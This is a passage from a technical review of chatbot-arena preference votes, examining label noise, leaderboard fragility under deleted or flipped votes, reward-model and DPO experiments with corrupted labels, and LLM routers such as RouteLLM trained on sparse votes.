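Moondra and colleagues also report that most decisive votes cancel out, meaning that a vote for A over B has a matching vote for B over A. The share is nearly two-thirds in the abstract and 72% in the main text. Votes can cancel at this rate without any conflict between languages. For example, if 64% of voters prefer A and 36% prefer B, 72% of the votes cancel. The single ranking gave the winner a probability of at least 70% in only about a tenth of battles. That isn't a failure in itself, because an accurate forecast is often close to 50% when Arena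 pairs similar models.

Rankings for individual languages had much wider gaps between models than the overall ranking did, and they predicted the votes in their group much better. But this evidence has a serious weakness, because Moondra and colleagues tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, and some groups had as few as 50 votes. A ranking with 52 adjustable scores can fit 50 votes almost perfectly even if every vote is random, and its scores will then be very far apart.

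Randomly chosen groups of votes didn't produce such wide gaps. That would be good evidence that language matters if the random groups were as small as the language groups, but the paper doesn't give their sizes. It would be more convincing to fit each ranking on some of a language's votes and test it on the rest.

Sparse data also make some comparisons within a group very indirect. Among Italian prompts for creative writing, Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4.1 mini, and OpenAI's o3 beat an experimental Amazon model. Neither model in the first pair was ever compared directly with either model in the second, but the Bradley–Terry ranking still puts all four in order.

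The models' positions varied a lot between languages. The top five in the single ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average across language families, and Grok-4, third overall, came last in the family that includes Arabic and Hausa. Part of this movement occurs because the scores are close, with only 21 points between third place and tenth. Some of it probably reflects real differences, but these needn't be differences in taste. A model that writes clumsy Arabic will lose to one that writes it well, even if Arabic and English speakers want the same things from a chatbot.

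Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the single ranking with a small set of rankings. They count a vote as covered if any ranking in the set gives the winner a high enough probability. Five rankings cover more than 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the single ranking at the same threshold. But two rankings in exactly opposite orders, with large gaps between the models, would cover every vote and would not help predict any of them. Forecasting a vote requires choosing a ranking before seeing the vote. The choice could be based on the prompt's language, but the chosen sets combine rankings for groups such as Thai prompts and Romanian questions on specialist knowledge, and apply them to votes in every language.

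### Why the records leave causes open

Several things can change at once on a live website. A model's score may fall because it was paired with stronger opponents, because visitors sent different kinds of prompt, because the company altered the model, or because the site itself changed. LMArena found that its new interface in 2025 had shifted some scores, partly because visitors could now carry a winning answer into a battle between two new models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to do better when the earlier answers in the conversation came from Gemini models.

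Arena now publishes the full history of its leaderboard, which makes such shifts easier to see but doesn't show what caused them. The released votes also don't identify the voters, so in a language with a few hundred votes, a few people who vote often could account for much of what looks like a national preference.

Arena collects fewer votes on weak and old models, but if a predictor does badly on those models, the shortage of votes may not be the reason. Their answers might be harder to judge, or their votes might come from a time when people asked different questions. To isolate the effect of the shortage, researchers have to remove votes at random from a fixed set and retrain the predictor.

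## Experiments that corrupt or remove votes

Researchers isolate the effect of bad or missing votes by changing or deleting some votes in a fixed set and refitting the ranking or predictor. Most experiments on rankings use the 57,477 votes on 64 models that LMSYS released for its Kaggle contest, while those on learned systems use other collections of preferences.

### Random votes and the leaderboard

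Zhao, Rush and Goyal treated the recorded votes as correct and replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of them with random votes, like those indifferent visitors might cast. They looked at how the ranks of three models changed.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral-7B | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13B | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

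They conclude that a model can shift by five places when 10% of votes are careless, and two of the three models did move that far. But Llama-2-13B was two places down at 5% and five places up at 10%, which looks like chance. Random votes don't change the expected order, so any reshuffling depends on which votes the simulation replaced and what the random replacements were. A second run could have moved the same models the other way.

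The likely size of this luck follows from the variance of the votes. Suppose a model has $n$ votes, each with variance $v$, so that its number of wins has variance $nv$. Replacing a tenth of the votes changes that number by the sum of $n/10$ differences between two independent votes. Each difference has variance $2v$, so the total change has variance $0.2nv$. The typical shift is therefore $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 45%, of the standard error that the model's score already had, so the original ranks already had more uncertainty than the experiment added.

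The three models together took part in fewer than 10% of the battles, which is under about 1,900 each on average. With 1,900 battles against evenly matched opponents, a model's score has a standard error of about 8 points, and replacing a tenth of the votes typically moves it by about 3.5 points. A shift that small can drop a model five places only if its neighbours have nearly the same scores. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so readers can't tell whether the models between 34th and 41st place really differed.

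Real carelessness is probably concentrated among certain annotators. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated this by disturbing annotators in four ways. Its method, which estimates each annotator's reliability along with the models' scores, cut the inconsistency of the scores to 30% of the level under traditional Elo ratings. Part of the gain may come just from abandoning Elo, as Arena had already done.

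### Removing the most influential votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. There are about 1.65 billion ways to pick just two votes out of 57,477, so trying every combination is impractical, and they instead estimated the effect of each vote separately.

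They start from the fitted scores. For vote $n$, let $y_n$ be 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and let $p_n$ be the fitted probability that it would win. Let $x_n$ be a list with 1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for all the others. Removing the vote changes the list of scores by approximately

$$-H^{-1}x_n\,(y_n - p_n)$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how much information the votes contain about the scores. The last factor measures how surprising the vote was. If the scores gave a model a 95% chance and it lost, that vote has almost twice the effect of an otherwise similar vote in an even match.

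They then delete the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead of its rival and refit the scores from scratch. If the order reverses, the result is certain, because the new fit is exact. If it doesn't, deleting a different set of votes might still reverse it, since the method can miss votes that matter only in combination.

Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, was enough to make two preview versions of GPT-4 trade places at the top of the ranking. The paper is inconsistent about which preview led originally. Both votes were upsets in which the same preview lost, to Vicuna-13B on a question about Python packages and to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th, on ideas for C++ projects. GPT-5.1 rated GPT-4's answer clearly better both times. But the method is designed to favour surprising votes, so these two don't show how common mistaken votes are.

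Deleting two votes changed the top-ranked model only because the leaders were practically tied. If each had 3,000 battles, deleting two upset losses would raise a model's score by about half a point, while the standard error of each score would be more than 6 points. A half-point lead means a 50.1% chance of winning. The swap therefore hardly matters to a preference predictor, whose forecast for the pair would move from just above 50% to just below it.

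Huang, Shen and colleagues checked the role of near-ties by deleting all the second-placed model's battles. It then took 38 votes to change the leader. When they deleted the battles of the second- to fifth-placed models, it took 63 votes, still only about 0.1% of the data.

They also ran the search on other collections, including basketball results.

| Data | Votes or games | Removed to change the leader | Share |
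|---|---|---|---|
| Arena text battles, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.016% |
| Arena text battles, LLM judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Arena image questions | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| Arena web development | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Arena search | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, LLM judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, expert votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

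The basketball result shows that a ranking can be this fragile without any careless judgements, because nobody votes on who won a game. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions, is more robust because of its expert annotators and better prompts. That may be right, but MT-bench also compares only six models, so its top two may be further apart.

### Why the worst case differs from random noise

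When Huang, Shen and colleagues deleted 1% of the Arena votes at random (about 575 votes), the same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials. With 0.1% deleted, it stayed on top 97% of the time. Removing just two carefully chosen votes, however, changed the leader. On every other data set, deleting 1% at random never did.

The chosen votes all shift the ranking in the same direction, so their effects add up. Most random votes don't involve either leader, and those that do pull in both directions and largely cancel out. Scattered voting mistakes behave the same way. The 0.003% figure is therefore almost no guide to how much annotator noise a leaderboard can tolerate, though it does show that the data couldn't separate first place from second. People who deliberately manipulate a leaderboard can also do more damage per vote than careless voters, because all their votes shift the ranking in the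 direction they want.

Confidence intervals only partly address near-ties. Arena has also published ranks that treat models as tied when their intervals overlap. Under that system, 29 votes, or 0.05% of the data, were enough to change which models ranked first.

### Adding and flipping votes

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) extended the method to added and flipped votes. On the same Arena data, flipping three votes, deleting five or adding nine was enough to change the top-ranked model. Flipping a vote is the same as deleting it and adding its opposite, which would explain why fewer flips are needed.

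Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed five deletions, while the earlier study needed two. Neither search is exhaustive, so fewer deletions might be enough in either case, and differences in how the studies treat ties could also matter. The gap is much wider for web development, where Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed 179 deletions and the earlier study needed 18. They changed the same leader by flipping only 12 votes, which should correspond to roughly 24 deletions, so their search for deletions probably missed a much smaller set.

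They also set a stricter test, in which the lower model must overtake the higher one by enough that their 95% intervals no longer overlap. That took 13 times as many changes on average. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place on Arena, the number of flips needed rose from one to 12. By the usual standard-error formula, 12 flips can produce such a reversal only if at least one of the two models has a few hundred battles at most. The result therefore probably reflects a shortage of votes on one or both models more than it reflects the leaderboard in general.

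The rest of the ranking was fairly stable. Flipping 30 well-chosen votes lowered Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, from 1 to about 0.985, which means about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed order. Flipping 30 random votes changed almost nothing.

Removing a whole model had a larger effect. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted every battle involving the most influential model, 6.2% of the data, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. A site does something similar when it discards the record of a withdrawn model. The changes could come from losing indirect evidence or from the limits of giving each model a single score, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The result is again a worst case, since the deleted model was the most influential one.

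### Training on flipped labels

A reward model or chatbot learns from the text of the answers, so a wrong label on one pair can affect how it judges others. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early set of controlled experiments on this in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They treated the preferences of a reward model with 11 billion parameters as correct for every pair of answers, then corrupted these labels and used them to train a much smaller language model, T5-Large, by DPO.

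They produced errors in three ways:

- flipping a fixed share of labels at random
- choosing each winner with a probability that depends on the score gap, so that most errors fall on close pairs
- adding random error to each answer's score before comparing the two

The study measured how often the large reward model preferred the trained model's answers to those of the same model before DPO. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each extra 10 percentage points of errors lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong but did harm at 50%. At the same error rate, all three kinds of error were about equally harmful.

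The shape of that curve fits the flip formula, in which the number of votes needed rises more and more steeply as the error rate approaches one half. But T5-Large has only 770 million parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to current models.

Of the newer experiments, Wu's is the closest to a preference predictor. Wu trained reward models on 160,800 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dialogue data after flipping some of the labels, then tested them on pairs with their original labels. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained chatbots by DPO on partly flipped labels and compared their answers with those of a chatbot trained on the original labels. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports DPO results on helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and summaries. The table shows the results by the share of labels flipped.

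| System and measure | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, change in accuracy (points) | 0 | −0.9 | −2.5 | −4.5 | – | −17.4 |
| DPO, win rate against DPO on original labels | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% | – | – |
| DPO, helpful dialogue, wins | 80% | – | 77% | – | 70% | – |
| DPO, harmless dialogue, wins | 65% | – | 63% | – | 61% | – |
| DPO, summaries, wins | 51% | – | 40% | – | 29% | – |

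With half the votes flipped, accuracy should be no better than guessing, so Wu's reward model must have started at about 67%. If roughly 10% of Arena's votes are wrong, as the comparison with experts suggested, and the errors are random, a reasonable guess is that a reward model with this much data loses about one point of accuracy.

The DPO results vary much more by task. Flipping 20% of labels lowered scores by 11 points on summaries but by only two or three on dialogue. The evaluations are noisy too. On harmless dialogue, the share of comparisons lost fell from 23% to 9% when 40% of labels were flipped, because ties became more common. With ties counted as half-wins, the model trained on the corrupted labels did better than the one trained on the original labels.

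### Accuracy can hide lost confidence

Wu argues that the small drops in accuracy hide serious damage. For a small reward model, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were swapped. For a larger one, it halved at about 33%. The flip formula predicts that a slight preference should halve at 25%, which lies between the two results.

A smaller gap suits a predictor of noisy votes but makes forecasts of considered judgement underconfident. This underconfidence would show up in log loss on carefully checked labels, but not in accuracy.

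Wu also used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers, and graded the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit over picking at random shrank as more labels were swapped, and vanished at 50%. This comparison somewhat favors the original model, because it graded its own picks. At 50%, the labels held no information about which answer was better, yet the reward model still tended to score longer answers higher. Noise may therefore make a predictor rely more on superficial features.

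### When noise rates aren't comparable

Corrupting the same percentage of votes can do very different amounts of damage, depending on the method. Replacing 10% of votes with a random choice between two answers flips only 5% of all votes. If ties are a third option, about 3.3% flip and another 3.3% become ties.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports an experiment with labels on a seven-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. A random label then favours the wrong answer three times in seven. The reward models, built on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, gave these accuracies on two standard tests:

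| Labels replaced at random | Labels favouring the wrong answer (approx.) | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

A reward model was still 76% accurate after half its labels were corrupted, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because only about a fifth of the labels pointed the wrong way. The same experiment also moved labels one step up or down the scale, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses one. Accuracy on RewardBench varied between 80.8% and 84.6% with no clear trend, and was highest when every label had moved. Differences of three or four points between single runs may therefore be chance.

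The "clean" results in these experiments usually come from data that already contained some noise, and added errors combine with it. If 10% of votes are wrong and a researcher flips another 10% at random, 18% end up wrong rather than 20%, because some of the flips correct existing errors.

A high rate of wrong labels can be harmless if it reflects disagreement. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a simulation in which 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model favored the worse answer. The results still followed the growth curve that the paper's theory predicts, though slightly less closely. A predictor can learn the right probabilities from such votes, but the paper suggests it may need more of them.

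### Errors on close pairs

Voters probably make most of their mistakes on answers of similar quality, and the evidence is mixed on whether these mistakes do more harm than random ones. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the small reward model disagreed with the original one on 40% of test pairs. The disagreement was 23% after swapping the 30% with the largest gaps and 20% after swapping a random 30%. But Gao and colleagues found that errors concentrated on close pairs did no more harm than random errors.

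One likely reason is that Gao and colleagues' errors at worst made the labels on the closest pairs random, whereas Wu reversed all of them, which consistently trains a predictor toward the wrong preference. Votes from people who can't tell two answers apart are closer to random than to reversed, unless the voters share a habit such as picking the longer answer. This doesn't explain why reversing the clearest pairs did so little damage.

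The amount of training data probably matters as well. Wu's reward model, trained on 160,800 pairs, lost 0.9 points with about 10% of labels wrong and 4.5 points with about 30% wrong. The reward model in *Beyond Binary Preferences* was trained on fewer than 9,000 pairs. With about 10% of labels wrong, it lost 3.9 points on RewardBench and none on RM-Bench, and with about 30% wrong, it lost 12.1 and 5.7. The models and tests also differed, but theory predicts that noise does more harm when votes are scarce. A prompt-only predictor should therefore be more vulnerable than a reward model, because it has more weights to learn from the same votes, but none of these experiments trained such a predictor.

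## Routers trained on few votes: the RouteLLM experiments

*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest test of a prompt-only predictor trained on few votes. It uses Arena votes to train routers that choose between an expensive model, a preview version of GPT-4, and a cheap one, Mixtral 8x7B. By the paper's estimate, GPT-4 cost about $24.70 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and Mixtral $0.24, so sending a prompt to Mixtral instead of GPT-4 cuts its cost by about 99%.

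RouteLLM started with 80,000 battles, held out 5,000 for validation and dropped prompts shorter than 16 characters. This left 65,000 comparisons among 64 models, 81% of them in English. The length rule must have removed about 10,000 comparisons, or 13%. Greetings alone probably don't account for that many. RouteLLM reports no results with the short prompts left in, so we don't know whether removing them helped.

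Ong and colleagues call the remaining data sparse because the average pair of models has less than 0.1% of the labels. That percentage depends only on the number of models, so it would be the same even if the site had collected 65 million votes. The average number of votes per pair, about 32, is a better measure of sparsity.

### Grouping models into tiers

To get more votes for each comparison, RouteLLM sorts the models into ten tiers by leaderboard score, choosing boundaries that keep scores within each tier as close as possible. The seven models in the top two tiers form the strong class, and the 17 models in the third tier form the weak class. The router learns how likely a strong-class model is to beat a weak-class one on a given prompt, regardless of which two models were compared.

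Seven strong and 17 weak models form 119 pairs. If votes were spread evenly, those pairs would have about 3,800 votes in total, compared with 32 for the GPT-4 preview against Mixtral alone. The paper doesn't give the real number. SQL accounts for 0.6% of prompts, or about 23 of the 3,800 votes, so grouping models helps much more with the shortage of votes per pair than with the shortage per kind of prompt.

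Grouping assumes that the models in a tier win and lose on the same kinds of prompt. Suppose one weak model beats the strong class 40% of the time on writing and 10% on code, while another does the reverse. If their votes are pooled in equal numbers, the weak class wins 25% of the time on both, and the router learns no difference between writing and code. A company whose only weak model is the first one should send it the writing prompts and send the code prompts to the strong model.

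Models in the same tier may fail on different prompts, because similar leaderboard scores mean only that they win about equally often overall. The weak class contains Mixtral, Claude 2.1, Llama-2-70B and Starling-7B, which came from different developers and differed greatly in size. It also contains three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but a fourth is one tier lower. Ong and colleagues didn't train a router without tiers, so their results don't separate the benefits of grouping from its drawbacks.

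### The four routers

Each router estimates the probability that the strong class would win on a prompt, and sends the prompt to the strong model if the estimate reaches a chosen threshold. A higher threshold saves more money. The four routers differ in how much they have to learn from the votes.

Similarity-weighted ranking needs no training. For every new prompt, it refits a Bradley–Terry model to all the old votes, with more weight on votes from similar prompts. An OpenAI program turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the weight of an old vote is

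$$\omega = 10^{\,1+S}$$

where $S$ is the rescaled similarity between the two embeddings. A near-identical prompt, with $S$ close to 1, has a weight of about 100, and an unrelated one, with $S$ at 0, has a weight of 10. Since most old votes concern unrelated prompts, the forecast should usually stay fairly close to the ordinary leaderboard's.

Matrix factorisation, a technique from film recommendation, uses the same embeddings but learns a score for each combination of model $M$ and prompt $q$:

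$$\delta(M,q) = w_2^{\top}\big(v_M \odot (W_1^{\top} v_q + b)\big)$$

$v_q$ is the prompt's fixed embedding, and $v_M$ is a list of numbers learned for the model. The matrix $W_1$ and the list $b$ convert the embedding into a list of the same length as $v_M$. The router multiplies the two lists entry by entry ($\odot$) and adds up the results with weights $w_2$ to get the model's score. The difference between two models' scores gives a win probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

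The other two routers are language models that read the prompt directly. BERT, released by Google in 2018, has about 110 million parameters, and Llama 3 8B has eight billion. Training adjusts all the parameters in both models.

### Average performance gap recovered

A router's quality depends on how often it may use the strong model, so Ong and colleagues score it across all budgets. Let $r_s$ and $r_w$ be the average test scores of the strong and weak models, and let $r(c)$ be the router's average when it sends a share $c$ of prompts to the strong one. The share of the gap that it recovers, and the average of that share over all budgets, are

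$$\text{PGR}(c) = \frac{r(c)-r_w}{r_s-r_w}, \qquad \text{APGR} = \int_0^1 \text{PGR}(c)\,dc$$

APGR stands for average performance gap recovered, where the gap is between the weak and strong models. A router that picks prompts at random recovers 30% of the gap by sending 30% of calls to the strong model, and the same holds for other percentages, so its APGR is about 0.50. A router does better if it sends the strong model the prompts on which the weak one falls furthest short. A score below 0.50 means the router tends to pick the wrong prompts.

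APGR is a share of a gap, so the practical effect of a higher APGR depends on the size of the gap. An increase of 0.10 in APGR corresponds to about 0.1 points on MT Bench's ten-point scale, 1.2 percentage points on MMLU and 2.2 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

### Results with and without added labels

Ong and colleagues tested every router first with the Arena votes alone and then with extra labels. For MT Bench and GSM8K, they added about 120,000 comparisons between GPT-4 and Mixtral answers, which GPT-4 judged for about $700. For MMLU, they added about 1,500 of its validation questions and used the answer key to see which model was right.

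| Router | MT Bench, votes | MT Bench, votes + judge | MMLU, votes | MMLU, votes + answer key | GSM8K, votes | GSM8K, votes + judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 0.610 | 0.759 | 0.473 | 0.603 | 0.475 | 0.568 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.580 | 0.802 | 0.524 | 0.597 | 0.475 | 0.565 |
| BERT | 0.391 | 0.751 | 0.502 | 0.572 | 0.438 | 0.531 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.573 | 0.679 | 0.499 | 0.600 | 0.461 | 0.622 |

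Every router improved on every test. On MT Bench, the matrix-factorisation router recovered half the gap by sending 13% of prompts to GPT-4, compared with 25% when trained only on votes and 49% for random routing. The paper's largest reported saving, a factor of 3.66, is the ratio of 49% to 13%, so it is a saving over random routing at the same quality, not over always using GPT-4.

When trained only on votes, three of the four routers beat random routing on MT Bench, but none did on GSM8K. All four GSM8K scores were below the 95% interval for random routing (about 0.49 to 0.51), though Ong and colleagues describe them as close to random. If the routers had learned nothing about mathematics, we would expect some to score above 0.50. The votes may have taught them a pattern that holds on Arena but not on school mathematics. However, the four routers share training data, so their results aren't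 independent.

### Why the larger routers did worst on MT Bench

Ong and colleagues attribute the poor MT Bench scores of BERT and Llama to a shortage of data, which hurts high-capacity routers most. This is plausible because similarity-weighted ranking and matrix factorisation represent text with fixed embeddings and learn little beyond how prompts relate to wins. Training BERT and Llama on 65,000 votes can change every parameter, so they can more easily fit chance patterns in the data, including mistaken votes.

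But size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama is about 70 times larger than BERT and scored 0.573, almost level with matrix factorisation and well above the interval for random routing. Only BERT did worse than random. And on MMLU, BERT beat similarity-weighted ranking, the router with the least to learn. MT Bench has only 160 questions, counting follow-ups, so luck could account for part of BERT's low score there. Ong and colleagues say that routers trained on the same data can differ widely on a test without a clear explanation.

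A larger experiment supports the data-shortage explanation, but only slightly. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained eight kinds of router on 23,027 prompts and then on 302,371, with nine models' answers to each prompt marked right or wrong. The extra data raised average accuracy by 0.47 percentage points when the part of the router that reads the prompt stayed fixed, and by 0.77 points when training could adjust it. The more flexible routers thus gained only 0.3 points more. Even the smaller set had about 207,000 labels, three times the number of Arena votes, so the experiment doesn't cover the range where a shortage should do the most harm.

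### Similarity between training and test prompts

On MMLU and GSM8K, Ong and colleagues blame the weak results on prompts unlike those in the Arena data. They measured this with a similarity score. For each test prompt $b_i$, they found the most similar training prompt $d_j$, and then averaged over the $n$ test prompts:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \cos(b_i, d_j)$$

Cosine similarity compares two embeddings and is 1 when they point in the same direction. The table lists the scores beside the average APGR of the four routers.

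| Test | Training labels | Similarity | Average APGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Votes | 0.482 | 0.50 |
| GSM8K | Votes | 0.493 | 0.46 |
| GSM8K | Votes + judge | 0.534 | 0.57 |
| MMLU | Votes + answer key | 0.568 | 0.59 |
| MT Bench | Votes | 0.608 | 0.54 |
| MT Bench | Votes + judge | 0.653 | 0.75 |

The two columns mostly rise together, which fits the idea that a router needs training prompts close to the ones it will route. However, adding data can never lower this score, because each test prompt keeps its nearest neighbour unless the new data contains a closer one. Within each test, any added data that improved the routers would therefore have produced the same pattern, whatever the reason for the improvement.

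MT Bench with votes alone also doesn't fit the pattern. Its training prompts matched the test more closely than the prompts for either of the other tests did, even with extra labels added for those tests, but the routers did worse on it on average. Similar prompts apparently aren't enough if their labels are noisy or are about other models.

### What else changed with the added labels

It is tempting to read the improvement as the cost of label sparsity, since scores rose when labels became plentiful. But the 120,000 judge labels changed four things at once:

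- the amount of data, which nearly tripled
- the source of the labels, from thousands of visitors to one LLM judge
- the prompts, which came from Nectar, a separate collection
- the models compared, from 64 mixed models to GPT-4 and Mixtral alone

The last change may have been the most important. The Arena data probably held a few dozen votes between the two models the router chose between, while the judge labels supplied 120,000 comparisons of Mixtral with a version of GPT-4. Those comparisons reduce sparsity for that pair, but they also remove any error caused by grouping unlike models into tiers.

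The amount of data seems to matter less. The 1,500 answer-key labels enlarged the training set by only about 2%, but raised APGR on MMLU by 0.07 to 0.13. The labels were for questions from the same exam and for the right pair of models. BERT's results also suggest that quantity matters less. The paper gives one training length for BERT, about 2,000 steps. If both runs used it, BERT processed the same number of examples each time, so its rise from 0.391 to 0.751 on MT Bench came from different examples rather than more of them.

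Using GPT-4's verdicts as labels is also a problem on MT Bench, because an LLM judge scores that test too. A router trained on these verdicts may learn which prompts make an LLM judge prefer GPT-4's answer, and then do well on MT Bench whether or not people share those preferences. The paper does not test whether the added labels made the routers better at predicting human votes.

The routers must have learned more than the judge's taste from the judge labels, because the same 120,000 labels raised the average APGR by 0.11 on GSM8K, where answers are right or wrong. The increase on MT Bench was 0.21. Some of the difference could arise because MT Bench is scored by the same kind of judge that produced the labels, though the two tests also differ in many other ways.

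*Meta-Router* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of the label source more cleanly, because it kept the pair of models and the pool of prompts the same. The task was to route 5,000 health conversations to either Gemini 2.5 Pro or the much smaller Gemma 3 12B. GPT-5-mini scored the answers against rubrics written by physicians and, separately, chose the answer it preferred without seeing the rubrics. Routers trained on a simple mixture of the two kinds of label did little better than random routing, even when 1,000 of the labels were rubric scores. Routers that first estimated how preferences differed from rubric scores on each kind of prompt did better. The experiment shows that a mismatch between label sources can hurt a router. It doesn't show how far Arena voters would differ from the rubrics, because both kinds of label came from a language model.

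Separating the four changes would take a different design. Ong and colleagues could have added judge labels for the same Arena battles, which would have changed only the source, or removed human votes at random, which would have changed only the amount, but they did neither.

### Routing between models outside the training data

One result counts against the idea that the routers merely memorised the differences between GPT-4 and Mixtral. Ong and colleagues used the routers trained with judge labels, without retraining them, to choose between Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet and between Llama 3.1 70B and 8B. None of these four models was in the training data.

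APGR on MT Bench ranged from 0.656 to 0.772 for the Claude pair and from 0.673 to 0.767 for the Llama pair, only slightly below the 0.679 to 0.802 for the original pair. The routers rank the prompts exactly as before and only the models that answer have changed, so the same prompts must tend to separate a stronger model from a weaker one in all three pairs. This lends some support to grouping models into tiers, which relies on different pairs having similar patterns.

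But the test used the same 160 MT Bench questions, again with an LLM judge, and didn't include the routers trained on votes alone. It therefore shows that what the routers learned carries over to new models. It doesn't show whether this would hold for new kinds of prompt, or whether human votes alone would have been enough to train the routers.

### Simple questions sent to the strong model

MT Bench mixes writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects, so a router can do well on it by recognising the subject. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, checked whether three of the routers trained with judge labels could tell easy prompts from hard ones within a subject. They collected prompts that a weak model could answer as well as a strong one, such as requests for programs that add up numbers and one-step arithmetic problems. The strong model was GPT-4o, and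 the weak ones were Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B. They also tested two commercial routers from Amazon, which chose between different pairs of models. The table shows the share of prompts sent to the strong model.

| Router | Simple code | Easy LeetCode problems | Simple maths | Translation | MT Bench writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| BERT | 100% | 100% | 98% | 93.8% | 45% |
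| Llama 3 8B | 92% | 100% | 100% | 97.9% | 55% |
| Amazon, Llama models | 32% | 24% | 70% | 65.3% | 75% |
| Amazon, Claude models | 30% | 7% | 64% | 79.5% | 70% |
| Random | 57% | 51% | 50% | 48.9% | 55% |

The three routers sent almost every easy coding and maths prompt to the strong model. When Kassem and colleagues added coding or maths keywords to prompts about other subjects, 98% of those prompts switched from the weak model to the strong one. The routers seem to have learned to send code and maths to the strong model regardless of difficulty. This matters because the strong model's advantage can vary a lot within a subject, as it did between basic Python and programming games in LMSYS's comparison by topic.

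The percentages depend on the threshold. Kassem and colleagues used the default threshold, but also found that raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the share of MT Bench maths questions sent to the strong model from 100% to 0%. Such a large drop over a narrow range suggests that the router gives most maths questions similar scores. A company could save money by raising the threshold, but this would also send more prompts on other subjects, such as role-play, to the weak model.

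The APGR results fit this account. GSM8K contains only school mathematics, so recognising the subject doesn't help a router, and even the judge-trained routers scored only 0.531 to 0.622. On MT Bench, where the subject is informative, they scored 0.679 to 0.802.

Kassem and colleagues suspect that the training data is unbalanced, with code and maths prompts mostly labelled as wins for the strong model, but they didn't confirm this because it would have meant sorting about 100,000 examples by subject. They also questioned the similarity score, because their simple prompts were closer to the training data than MT Bench was, so by that measure the routers should have handled them better. A shortage of votes per pair is an unlikely cause, since these routers had 120,000 labels for a single pair.

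### Routers with complete and incomplete labels

Routers trained on complete labels still fall well short of perfect choices, which suggests that sparse labels are not the main limit. In the experiment with 302,371 prompts, Lu and colleagues had a correctness label for every model on every training prompt. Their fine-tuned routers picked a model that answered correctly 69.4% of the time, about 13 percentage points less than an oracle that picks a correct model whenever there is one. A router that looks up similar training prompts and picks the models that did well on them also reached 69.4%.

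Comparing routers with an oracle is unfair in one respect, because the oracle's choices are based on how each answer turned out, information that a prompt-only predictor lacks. Mistakes in the labels explain little of the gap between them. When Lu and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt and used the majority result, about 93% of the gap remained. They found that routers mostly favour the models that do best overall, and that prompts only a few models answer correctly account for more than half of the gap. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that many routing methods perform about equally well and that several, including a commercial one, fail to beat the best single model. *RouterArena* (2025), which compares 12 routers, concludes that they make too little use of cheap models when those would be good enough.

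*Routing Should Pay for Itself* (Lai, Bian and colleagues, 2026) runs the opposite experiment, removing labels to see how much worse a router performs. Its router, SaveRouter, is designed for incomplete labels. It sorts prompts into groups, such as tasks, and tries a few models on each training prompt, favouring those that look good or have rarely been tried in that group. It then estimates each model's quality in each group, relying on the group's difficulty and the model's overall quality where there are few results. Finally, it adjusts the estimate for the individual prompt.

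On a test with 12 models and 2,489 training prompts, the best score varied little with the number of models tried per prompt:

| Models tried per prompt | Share of labels used | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 62.2% |
| 2 | 17% | 63.1% |
| 4 | 33% | 63.4% |
| 12 | 100% | 63.1% |

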